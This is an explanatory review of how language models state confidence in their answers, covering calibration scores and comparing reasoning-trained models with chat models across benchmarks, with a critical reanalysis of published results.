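# Stated confidence in reasoning-trained language models and in standard chat models

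## What is stated confidence, and how is it scored?

Stated confidence is the probability a language model gives that its own answer is correct. Most papers call it verbalized confidence. For example, if a user asks which Athenian created the Council of 500 and how likely the answer is to be correct, the model might reply "Cleisthenes, 90%". A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "highly likely". A model is well calibrated if its 90% answers are right about nine times in ten and its 60% answers about six times in ten. Users can then use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

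In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to ask whether models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek-R1, give better confidence figures than ordinary chat models. Their results are mixed. To understand why, readers need to know what a confidence figure is, how the two kinds of model differ, and what the usual scores measure.

### Asking a model for a percentage

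A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it produces a stated confidence such as "90" the same way it produces an answer. Researchers get this confidence by asking for it in the prompt. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, either in one reply or in a second turn after the answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models pick one of ten labelled bins, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) up to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The format affects the result, sometimes a good deal.

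Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that stated confidence is connected to the model's internal state, at least in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They swapped the internal activations at the token just after an answer between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The stated confidence moved towards that of the question the activations came from, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. No request for a rating appears before that token, so an estimate must already exist by the time the answer is finished. Activations there explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures built from token probabilities together explained 10%. Most of the same tests gave similar results in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

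Much of the information in that internal estimate doesn't reach the printed number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes stated confidence and token-based confidence as two partly independent readouts of a richer internal signal. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated percentages in two small chat models to a small group of components in the middle and late layers. Adjusting ten of those components cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of factual questions by more than three quarters. Small models are especially bad at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer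 is right.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pooled correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and behavioural and internal signals of confidence, across five model architectures and six levels of task. This is hard to reconcile with the Gemma result unless the connection varies a lot with model and prompt. It probably does, since the same paper found that stated confidence does not carry over between slightly different prompts.

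Stated confidence is unreliable, but researchers use it mainly because the alternatives are often unavailable. Many commercial models return only text, so an outsider cannot see the probability the model gave to its answer. Tian and colleagues had to estimate that probability by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up, which multiplies the cost.

Token probabilities also measure how likely a particular wording is, which is slightly different from how likely the claim is to be true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the claim is nearly certain. A false sentence can also have a high probability if each word follows naturally from the last. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express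 Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". A stated percentage is at least about the claim, takes a few tokens to write, and works on any model that writes text.

### Chat models and reasoning models

Reasoning-trained models and standard chat models both start as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They differ in the training that follows.

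Developers make a chat model (also called an instruct or non-reasoning model) by instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a base model on example prompts with good replies. They usually then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce replies that score well with a second network trained on people's preferences. This tuning makes the model more useful but worsens its calibration, so the chat model is a rather weak baseline for judging the calibration of reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the calibration error of the answer probabilities by 13.1 points. When the researchers asked the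 models to state their confidence as a percentage instead, all six tuned models, used in the normal chat format, were again worse calibrated than their base versions.

A reasoning model gets further training that teaches it to write a long chain of thought, the working text that comes before the answer. The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). It replaces the preference network with an automatic check. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the reward is

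$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a first version, R1-Zero, from a base model without giving it human reasoning to copy. The company sampled 16 attempts at each question, rewarded correct final answers in the right format, and reinforced the attempts that scored above their group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The model also began to check its results and try other approaches, although the training did not directly reward either behavior. Yoon and colleagues call this pattern of exploring alternatives, verifying and backtracking "slow thinking".

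The released DeepSeek-R1 went through a longer training process. It began with some fine-tuning on readable reasoning, then reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then more fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reasoning model may therefore have had much of a chat model's training. The RLVR reward does not depend on stated confidence, so a correct answer earns $\alpha$ whether the model states 55% confidence or 99%.

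Many smaller reasoning models are made by distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. DeepSeek did this with open Qwen and Llama models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the distilled models performed better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues included one distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in their tests. If it is better calibrated than the corresponding chat model, reinforcement learning on the small model cannot be the reason, because DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning to distill it.

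Hybrid models can answer with or without a chain of thought, using one set of weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model, after its reasoning training, on a mixture of both kinds of reply. A flag in the prompt then turns thinking off, and the reply opens with an empty thinking block. Users can also set a thinking budget. When the chain of thought reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 40.1% with it off.

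Running Qwen3 with thinking on and off gives about the cleanest comparison available for a study of confidence, because the weights are the same in both modes. But Qwen3 has had reasoning training even when thinking is off, so it can't quite stand in for a standard chat model.

### Three scores and what they detect

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. Let $c_i$ be its stated confidence on question $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

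Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ answers, it compares the share of right answers with the mean confidence, and it averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Lower scores are better. Papers calculate the score differently (some square the gaps, some use bins with equal numbers of answers), so small differences across studies mean little.

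The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, again with lower values better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the level of confidence and looks only at the ranking. Take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie worth half. With $N_1$ right and $N_0$ wrong answers,

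$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_1N_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and random numbers would give 0.5. This separation is called discrimination.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer. Model B states 90% confidence in five answers and gets all five right, and states 50% confidence in the other five and gets one right.

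Model A's answers all fall in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is $(6\times0.1^2+4\times0.9^2)/10=0.33$. Its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Model B's answers fall into two bins of five. It was underconfident by 0.1 in the upper bin and overconfident by 0.3 in the lower, so its ECE is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.3=0.20$. Its Brier score is $(5\times0.1^2+1\times0.5^2+4\times0.5^2)/10=0.13$. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes $6\times4=24$ pairs. The five right answers at 90% rank above all four wrong ones, for 20 points, and the right answer at 50% ties with all four, for 2 more. The AUROC is $22/24$, or 0.92.

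Add a Model C, which also gets six right and gives 60% every time.

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 90% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on five, 50% on five | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| C | always 60% | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Model C has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence doesn't help someone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with any level of accuracy can get zero ECE by always stating its own average accuracy, which gives every answer the same confidence. Model B is more useful than Model C, even though its ECE is worse.

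The Brier score ranks B first, and a little algebra shows why. For a group of answers that share one confidence $c$ and have accuracy $a$, the mean squared error equals

$$(c-a)^2+a(1-a).$$

The first term is miscalibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains inside the group, and it shrinks when the model sorts likely successes from likely failures. Model A's Brier score of 0.33 is 0.09 plus 0.24. Model C has no miscalibration but the same second term, 0.24. Model B averages 0.05 for the first term and 0.08 for the second, so most of its lead over Model A comes from sorting. The second term also shrinks when a model gets nearly everything right, so Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different accuracy, and ECE has a similar problem.

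Overconfidence, in the strict sense, is mean confidence minus accuracy when that difference is positive. It is 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, because B's confidence is below its accuracy in one bin, which offsets part of the excess in the other.

### What researchers had learned about chat models by 2023

Lin and colleagues were the first to show that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence in words or numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its accuracy on that type of question. The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the model's stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.37 for token probabilities and 0.34 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division,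 the stated percentages did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and token probabilities did best.

Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence without fine-tuning them to do so. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was lower with stated confidence (0.024) than with token probabilities estimated from samples (0.078). ChatGPT's was also lower, at 0.068 compared with 0.140. Asking for several guesses before the probabilities often lowered ECE further. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on a set of science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Claude 1 was an exception, and its stated confidence on the science questions was less well calibrated than its estimated token probabilities. Stated confidence generally did better partly because RLHF had damaged the calibration of the token probabilities.

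Stated confidence looked much poorer when measured on its own. Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight datasets that included arithmetic, law and ethics. The models mostly gave percentages between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and may have been imitating how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.627, not far above chance.

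One of their results comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 93.6%, the model gave 100% confidence on every question, and ECE improved to 0.064. But AUROC fell to 0.5, as it must when every answer has the same confidence, so the percentages no longer helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

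Tian and colleagues also tried chains of thought and saw no consistent improvement in calibration. However, they asked the models for one sentence of explanation, and their questions mostly tested recall. They listed reasoning-heavy tasks as an open question.

Reasoning models write a very different chain of thought on those tasks, sometimes thousands of tokens long, with checks and abandoned attempts. Training a model to reason this way might make its final stated confidence more informative. It might instead mostly raise accuracy while stated confidence stays just as high, as step-by-step prompting did for GPT-4 on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues sampled three recent open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, so these models' stated confidence still clusters at high values.

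## Are reasoning models better calibrated than chat models built on the same base?

Reasoning models are usually better calibrated, at least among mid-sized open models. The main evidence is a benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families on six sets of questions. They report that the reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 settings. Their tables support a slightly lower count, and the size of the advantage depends a lot on how the researchers asked the models for their confidence, but the reasoning models did better fairly consistently.

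### The benchmark

All the models have about 32 billion parameters. Three of the six reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview) come from the Qwen2.5 family, so the researchers compared them with Qwen2.5-Instruct. They compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. Qwen3 is a hybrid model, so they compared it with thinking on and with thinking off.

The researchers used 1,000 questions from each dataset. They chose TriviaQA and NonambigQA because a chain of thought does little for accuracy on factual questions. The two kinds of model should get similar numbers right on these datasets, which makes their confidence easier to compare. The other four datasets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice exams. The researchers prompted every model to work out an answer step by step, assess its confidence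 in that answer, and then choose one of the ten labelled bins.

These are the results on the factual questions:

| Model | Type | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | chat | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | reasoning | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
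| OR1-Preview | reasoning | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| QwQ | reasoning | 0.768 | 0.063 | 0.807 | 0.535 | 0.226 | 0.757 |
| GLM-4 | chat | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | reasoning | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | chat | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | reasoning | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |
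| Qwen3, thinking off | hybrid | 0.711 | 0.207 | 0.650 | 0.511 | 0.403 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | hybrid | 0.768 | 0.063 | 0.807 | 0.535 | 0.226 | 0.757 |

R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA, but the reasoning model's ECE was a third of the chat model's. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than GLM-4 despite being 7 points less accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain its better results on those two measures.

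R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the confidence scale than Qwen2.5-Instruct, which put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two bins, "Highly likely" and "Almost certain". Above 60% confidence, R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy matched its confidence almost exactly. But its confidence rarely fell below 55%, which hurts calibration on harder questions. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, R1-Distill-Qwen was overconfident by about 20 percentage points on NonambigQA (about 69% mean confidence and 49% accuracy), and Qwen2.5-Instruct by about 29 (about 81% and 52%).

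On the multiple-choice sets, the reasoning models were nearly always more accurate as well, which confounds the calibration comparison, but some of the calibration gaps are large. On the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.039, against 0.230 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, their ECEs were 0.245 and 0.431. Every model's confidence on that part of SuperGPQA was a poor guide to which answers a user should check, with AUROC ranging from 0.537 to 0.593 for the reasoning models and from 0.516 to 0.567 for the chat models.

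### Is the count of 33 right?

A win in the benchmark means a better result on every calibration score. The count of 33 wins seems to leave out ECE on the multiple-choice sets, which the researchers report only in an appendix. R1-Distill-Qwen has a slightly worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094), so including these ECE results lowers the count to 32.

A more serious problem is that the preprint reports the same accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, to three decimal places, for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on across all six datasets. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. The shared figures may belong to QwQ, though the evidence is weak. When the researchers repeated the test with other answer formats, Qwen3 with thinking on had an accuracy of 0.742 on TriviaQA both times, compared with 0.768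 in the main table, a slightly larger shift than any other model showed. Counting the shared figures once leaves 26 wins in 30.

Some of the reasoning models' wins are also narrow. The researchers estimated the sampling noise for one pair of models by drawing five fresh sets of 1,000 questions. On TriviaQA, mean ECE was 0.100 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.051 for R1-Distill-Qwen, with standard deviations of about 0.015, so that difference is probably real. Mean AUROC was 0.774 and 0.789 respectively, with standard deviations of about 0.02, so that difference could easily be noise. In five of the settings where the reasoning model wins, its AUROC lead is below 0.02. The evidence that reasoning models state a more accurate level of confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that their confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

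### Three cases where the chat model ranked its answers better

The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues list are all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on the mathematical subsets of SuperGPQA (0.681 to 0.633) and MMLU-Pro (0.794 to 0.783). EXAONE-3.5-Instruct beat EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical subset of SuperGPQA (0.567 to 0.542).

Yoon and colleagues attribute the chat models' advantage in these cases to the multiple-choice format. A chat model works out an answer and looks for it among the options. It tends to state 95% confidence if it finds the answer, and 85% if it has to pick the nearest option instead. A missing answer is a good sign of a mistake, so these two confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although both are far too high. The researchers call this advantage unearned and point out that the reasoning models had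 better Brier scores in all three cases. But the reasoning models also got more answers right, which can improve a Brier score on its own, so the better scores don't by themselves show better calibration.

Part of this explanation is convincing, because the options do give a model information about whether an answer is right that an open question doesn't. But Yoon and colleagues also suggest that using only two bins helps a model's AUROC, and in general it doesn't. Suppose a model moves some of the answers it rated 95% down to 85%, splitting one bin into two. Its AUROC rises if the answers left at 95% are more accurate than the ones it moved, and falls only if they are less accurate.

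The reasoning models saw the same options, so it is unclear why two of them used the cue less. Perhaps they keep working until their answer matches an option, which would remove the signal. The benchmark doesn't test this.

### Did the procedure favour the reasoning models?

Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1) rarely followed the instruction to assess their own confidence. The researchers read 100 of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and found explicit reasoning about confidence in only four. They therefore let these models finish thinking, inserted a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process", and had them continue. The chat models got no inserted sentence in the main test, so the extra passage could have produced the reasoning models' advantage.

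To check this, Yoon and colleagues gave the chat models two turns as well, one to solve the problem and another to assess and state their confidence. The extra turn didn't help much and evidently isn't enough to close the gap. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.135 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and from 0.084 to 0.150 for GLM-4. AUROC fell for three of the four chat models on both factual datasets, and rose only for Qwen3 with thinking off. The control isn't an exact match, though, because the chat models answered a new request from the user while the reasoning models continued their own reasoning.

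A better check is to remove the inserted passage from the reasoning model, as the researchers did for R1-Distill-Qwen. Its ECE stayed well below that of the chat model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, at 0.063 on TriviaQA and 0.187 on NonambigQA. Its AUROC dropped to 0.763 and 0.718, just under the chat model's 0.769 and 0.720. So for this pair, the passage accounts for all of the reasoning model's lead in ranking but very little of its lead in calibration.

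In the main test, each model always wrote its most probable next token, but developers often recommend some randomness for reasoning models. With the recommended settings, R1-Distill-Qwen still had better ECE than the chat model (0.070 on TriviaQA, averaged over five runs), but its AUROC was again slightly worse on both datasets.

Yoon and colleagues also tried two prompts that earlier work had recommended for chat models. One asks for four candidate answers with a confidence for each. The other asks the model to reason in four steps and rate its confidence after each. They report that reasoning models still did consistently better, which is true for most pairs but not entirely for EXAONE. With four candidates, EXAONE-3.5-Instruct had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than EXAONE-Deep (0.771 against 0.763). With four steps, the Instruct model had a lower ECE on NonambigQA (0.269 against 0.288) and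 a marginally lower Brier score. EXAONE-Deep already had the smallest lead in ECE on the factual questions, and a better prompt removed some of that lead.

The answer format made more difference than any of these prompts. When models chose a verbal label with no probability attached, the results were much like the main test's, apart from two small losses in ECE for reasoning models. When models wrote a plain number such as 0.95, calibration got worse nearly everywhere, and more so for the reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, barely better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.195. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a worse ECE than their chat counterparts. The difference was tiny for two of them, but GLM-Z1 scored 0.306 against GLM-4's 0.217.

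With plain numbers, however, the reasoning models had higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. Their stated confidence was clearly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the chat models' was, but it was consistently too high. Yoon and colleagues consider plain numbers a poor format and give these results little weight. But users are likely to ask for a plain number, as Tian and colleagues did in 2023. Researchers who use plain numbers and report only ECE could easily conclude that reasoning training does not improve stated confidence, even with the same models and questions.

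### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Qwen3 allows a comparison with the weights held constant. The duplicated figures make the main table unsafe for this comparison, but the tests with other answer formats give Qwen3 its own results:

| Format and dataset | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | ECE, off | ECE, on | AUROC, off | AUROC, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label, TriviaQA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.169 | 0.079 | 0.673 | 0.778 |
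| Verbal label, NonambigQA | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.370 | 0.246 | 0.600 | 0.710 |
| Plain number, TriviaQA | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| Plain number, NonambigQA | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.379 | 0.380 | 0.659 | 0.725 |

Thinking improved AUROC in every row and ECE in every row but the last, where ECE did not change. Accuracy hardly changed on NonambigQA, so thinking itself seems to make this model's stated confidence more informative. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek reasoning model's stated confidence also became more reliable after a forced long chain of thought, even on simple factual questions.

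This doesn't show that reasoning training produces a better calibrated model than chat training would. With thinking off, Qwen3 had the worst ECE of the four non-reasoning models on both factual datasets in all three formats, so much of the gain from thinking may only make up for that poor starting point. With verbal labels and thinking on, Qwen3's ECE was 0.079 on TriviaQA, where the three ordinary chat models ranged from 0.077 to 0.116, and 0.246 on NonambigQA, where they ranged from 0.222 to 0.295. The comparison is rough because those models have different bases and different accuracies, but on this measure Qwen3 with thinking on looks fairly similar to an ordinary chat model.

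The switch also doesn't turn reasoning off completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the no-think mode of Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two mathematics sets and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Qwen3 left its thinking block empty as instructed but did some of the reasoning in the visible reply. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, its no-think replies averaged 4,062 tokens, against 1,729 for the chat model. On MATH500, they contained 646 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", while the chat model's replies contained none. Another language model, used as a judge, found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of no-think replies from three sizes of Qwen3.

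That last figure probably overstates the leak. The paper's example prompt asks the model to reason step by step, so some visible reasoning is expected, and the judge did not rate an ordinary chat model for comparison. The leak looks small by word count. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B wrote 83,703 such words with thinking on and less than 1% as many in no-think mode. On AIME and GPQA, the share was under 2%.

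Thinking behavior can leak into no-think mode far more under other training recipes. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter base model: one on replies with thinking, one on replies without it, and one on a mixture. In no-think mode on MATH500, the mixed model wrote 64,622 reflection words, about two-thirds of the 99,149 from the model trained only on replies with thinking. Training on replies with thinking first and mixing in the others afterwards, as Qwen's developers did, made the no-think replies much shorter.

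A leak of this kind makes the two modes more alike, so if slow thinking makes stated confidence better calibrated, the measured gap between thinking on and thinking off is, if anything, too small. Wang and colleagues did not ask their models for confidence, and they tested Qwen3 at 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and science. The size of the effect on a 32-billion-parameter model answering trivia is therefore unknown, though it is unlikely to be large.

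Their token counts raise a doubt about the multiple-choice results. Qwen3-8B averaged about 7,450 tokens on GPQA with thinking on. Yoon and colleagues capped replies at 8,192 tokens on the multiple-choice sets, and SuperGPQA is also graduate-level, so the cap may have cut short a fair number of chains of thought there. The 4,096-token cap on the factual questions should have been ample for most of them.

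The distinction between chat and reasoning models isn't sharp, because chat models may also be trained on reasoning data. According to the model card *GLM Z1 32B 0414*, the base model behind GLM-4 was pre-trained on a large amount of synthetic reasoning data, and its developers later used reinforcement learning to improve its coding and instruction following. GLM-4 also had the lowest ECE of the chat models on the factual questions, but one example can't show that the reasoning data was the cause.

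In the abstract of the conference version, Yoon and colleagues claim that their experiments end up "fully isolating" slow thinking as the source of the gains. They base this mainly on a further test, in which chat models improved when given a few examples of slow thinking. The Qwen3 results fit that claim reasonably well, since turning thinking on helped without changing the weights. But those results can't show whether reasoning training had made the no-think mode worse. Testing that would require comparing the stated confidence of a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base on matched data. An on-off test could be harder to repeat with Qwen's later releases, because the team returned to separate reasoning and chat models in July 2025 (Simon Willison, *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, 2025).

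Thinking doesn't always make a model more cautious. *The Cognitive Penalty* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5 9B with thinking on and off, using adversarial prompts designed to push it into a wrong decision. With thinking off, the model resisted every attempt and stated an average confidence of 0.954. With thinking on, it stated 0.946 when it resisted and 0.950 when it gave in. It gave in only three times, which is too few to measure how well its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. But in those three cases it was very confident in a wrong decision after a long chain of thought, on a kind of task that trivia and exam questions don't cover.

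### Does the advantage grow with model size?

In a smaller experiment with models of other sizes, Yoon and colleagues found that the gap between reasoning and chat models widened with model size. They expect slow thinking to become more useful for calibration as models improve.

That guess is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because the experiment covers only one dataset, NonambigQA, and one score, the Brier score. It suggests that studies of small models will tend to find a weaker advantage, or none. The benchmark includes no closed model such as o1 or Claude and no open model on the scale of the full DeepSeek-R1, so claims about those models need evidence from other tests.

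## Does the advantage hold across mathematics, science and factual questions?

The advantage is large on mathematics, science and logic problems, but it mostly disappears on hard factual questions, where small distilled models are worse calibrated than chat models from the same family. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested both kinds of question with the same models and prompts. Their factual results seem to contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who found a clear advantage on trivia for one of the same model pairs. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the two teams asked for confidence.

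### Eight models on six sets of questions

Zeng and colleagues tested models of three sizes. At 14 and 32 billion parameters (14B and 32B), they compared Qwen2.5-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen and with a version of R1-Distill-Qwen that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. These versions were DeepCoder at 14B, trained on coding problems, and Skywork-OR1-Preview at 32B, trained on mathematics and listed in the Yoon benchmark as OR1-Preview. At the largest size, they compared DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3.

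The reasoning tasks were AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA, and 150 logic problems from LiveBench. The factual tasks were SimpleQA, a set of short questions OpenAI designed to be hard for language models, and FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. In the main prompt, the models were asked for a "best guess" and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Replies could run to 32,000 tokens, so the limit probably cut short few chains of thought.

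Each cell below gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets. On the two factual sets, ECE covers only the questions a model attempted, while accuracy seems to cover all of them.

| Model | Type | AIME | GPQA | SuperGPQA | LiveBench | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 0.760 (11%) | 0.469 (36%) | 0.514 (29%) | 0.540 (38%) | 0.625 (6%) | 0.436 (38%) |
| R1-Distill-14B | distilled | 0.342 (47%) | 0.244 (54%) | 0.386 (41%) | 0.265 (59%) | 0.719 (6%) | 0.523 (32%) |
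| DeepCoder-14B | distilled, then RL | 0.222 (58%) | 0.225 (56%) | 0.378 (41%) | 0.222 (63%) | 0.705 (5%) | 0.514 (33%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 0.752 (10%) | 0.411 (39%) | 0.446 (31%) | 0.472 (43%) | 0.623 (5%) | 0.438 (35%) |
| R1-Distill-32B | distilled | 0.240 (66%) | 0.217 (63%) | 0.352 (48%) | 0.152 (73%) | 0.702 (7%) | 0.483 (36%) |
| Skywork-32B | distilled, then RL | 0.183 (51%) | 0.174 (64%) | 0.298 (50%) | 0.074 (85%) | 0.624 (7%) | 0.442 (36%) |
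| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.570 (23%) | 0.354 (49%) | 0.427 (39%) | 0.389 (50%) | 0.515 (21%) | 0.356 (52%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 0.136 (68%) | 0.082 (69%) | 0.160 (60%) | 0.081 (89%) | 0.324 (30%) | 0.299 (54%) |

### Mathematics, science and logic

On all four reasoning tasks, the distilled models have a lower ECE than the chat models, and the models with further reinforcement learning have the lowest. On GPQA at 32B, ECE falls from 0.411 for the chat model to 0.217 with distillation and 0.174 with further reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement comes with distillation. The further drop of 0.043 is hard to tell from noise on its own, because chance can easily move accuracy by three or four points on 198 questions. But the effect is probably real, because reinforcement learning lowered ECE on all four tasks at both sizes, even though neither DeepCoder nor Skywork had trained on science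 questions.

The calibration gain from reinforcement learning is less robust than Zeng and colleagues suggest. They also tried a two-turn "self-reflection" prompt, in which the model answers first and then rates its confidence after seeing the problem and its solution again. With that prompt, reinforcement learning slightly worsened ECE in five of the eight comparisons, including all four at 14B. The advantage of reasoning models over chat models was much more consistent, appearing on every reasoning task, at every model size and with all three prompts.

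Accuracy also rises sharply in these comparisons, which could lower ECE without any change in stated confidence. But higher accuracy can't explain every case, since Skywork's AIME accuracy was 14 points lower than R1-Distill-32B's and its ECE was still lower.

The reasoning models' confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better on most of these tasks. On the LiveBench problems, AUROC at 32B was 0.556 for the chat model, 0.777 for the distilled model and 0.876 for Skywork. The 14B chat model scored 0.489, so its confidence was no better than chance at identifying mistakes. The exception was SuperGPQA, where DeepSeek-R1's ECE was less than half of V3's but its AUROC was only 0.657, against 0.645 for V3. At 32B, the chat model scored 0.644 and Skywork 0.665. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, so many of its questions may depend on whether a model knows a specialised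 fact, and a long chain of thought gives little evidence about that.

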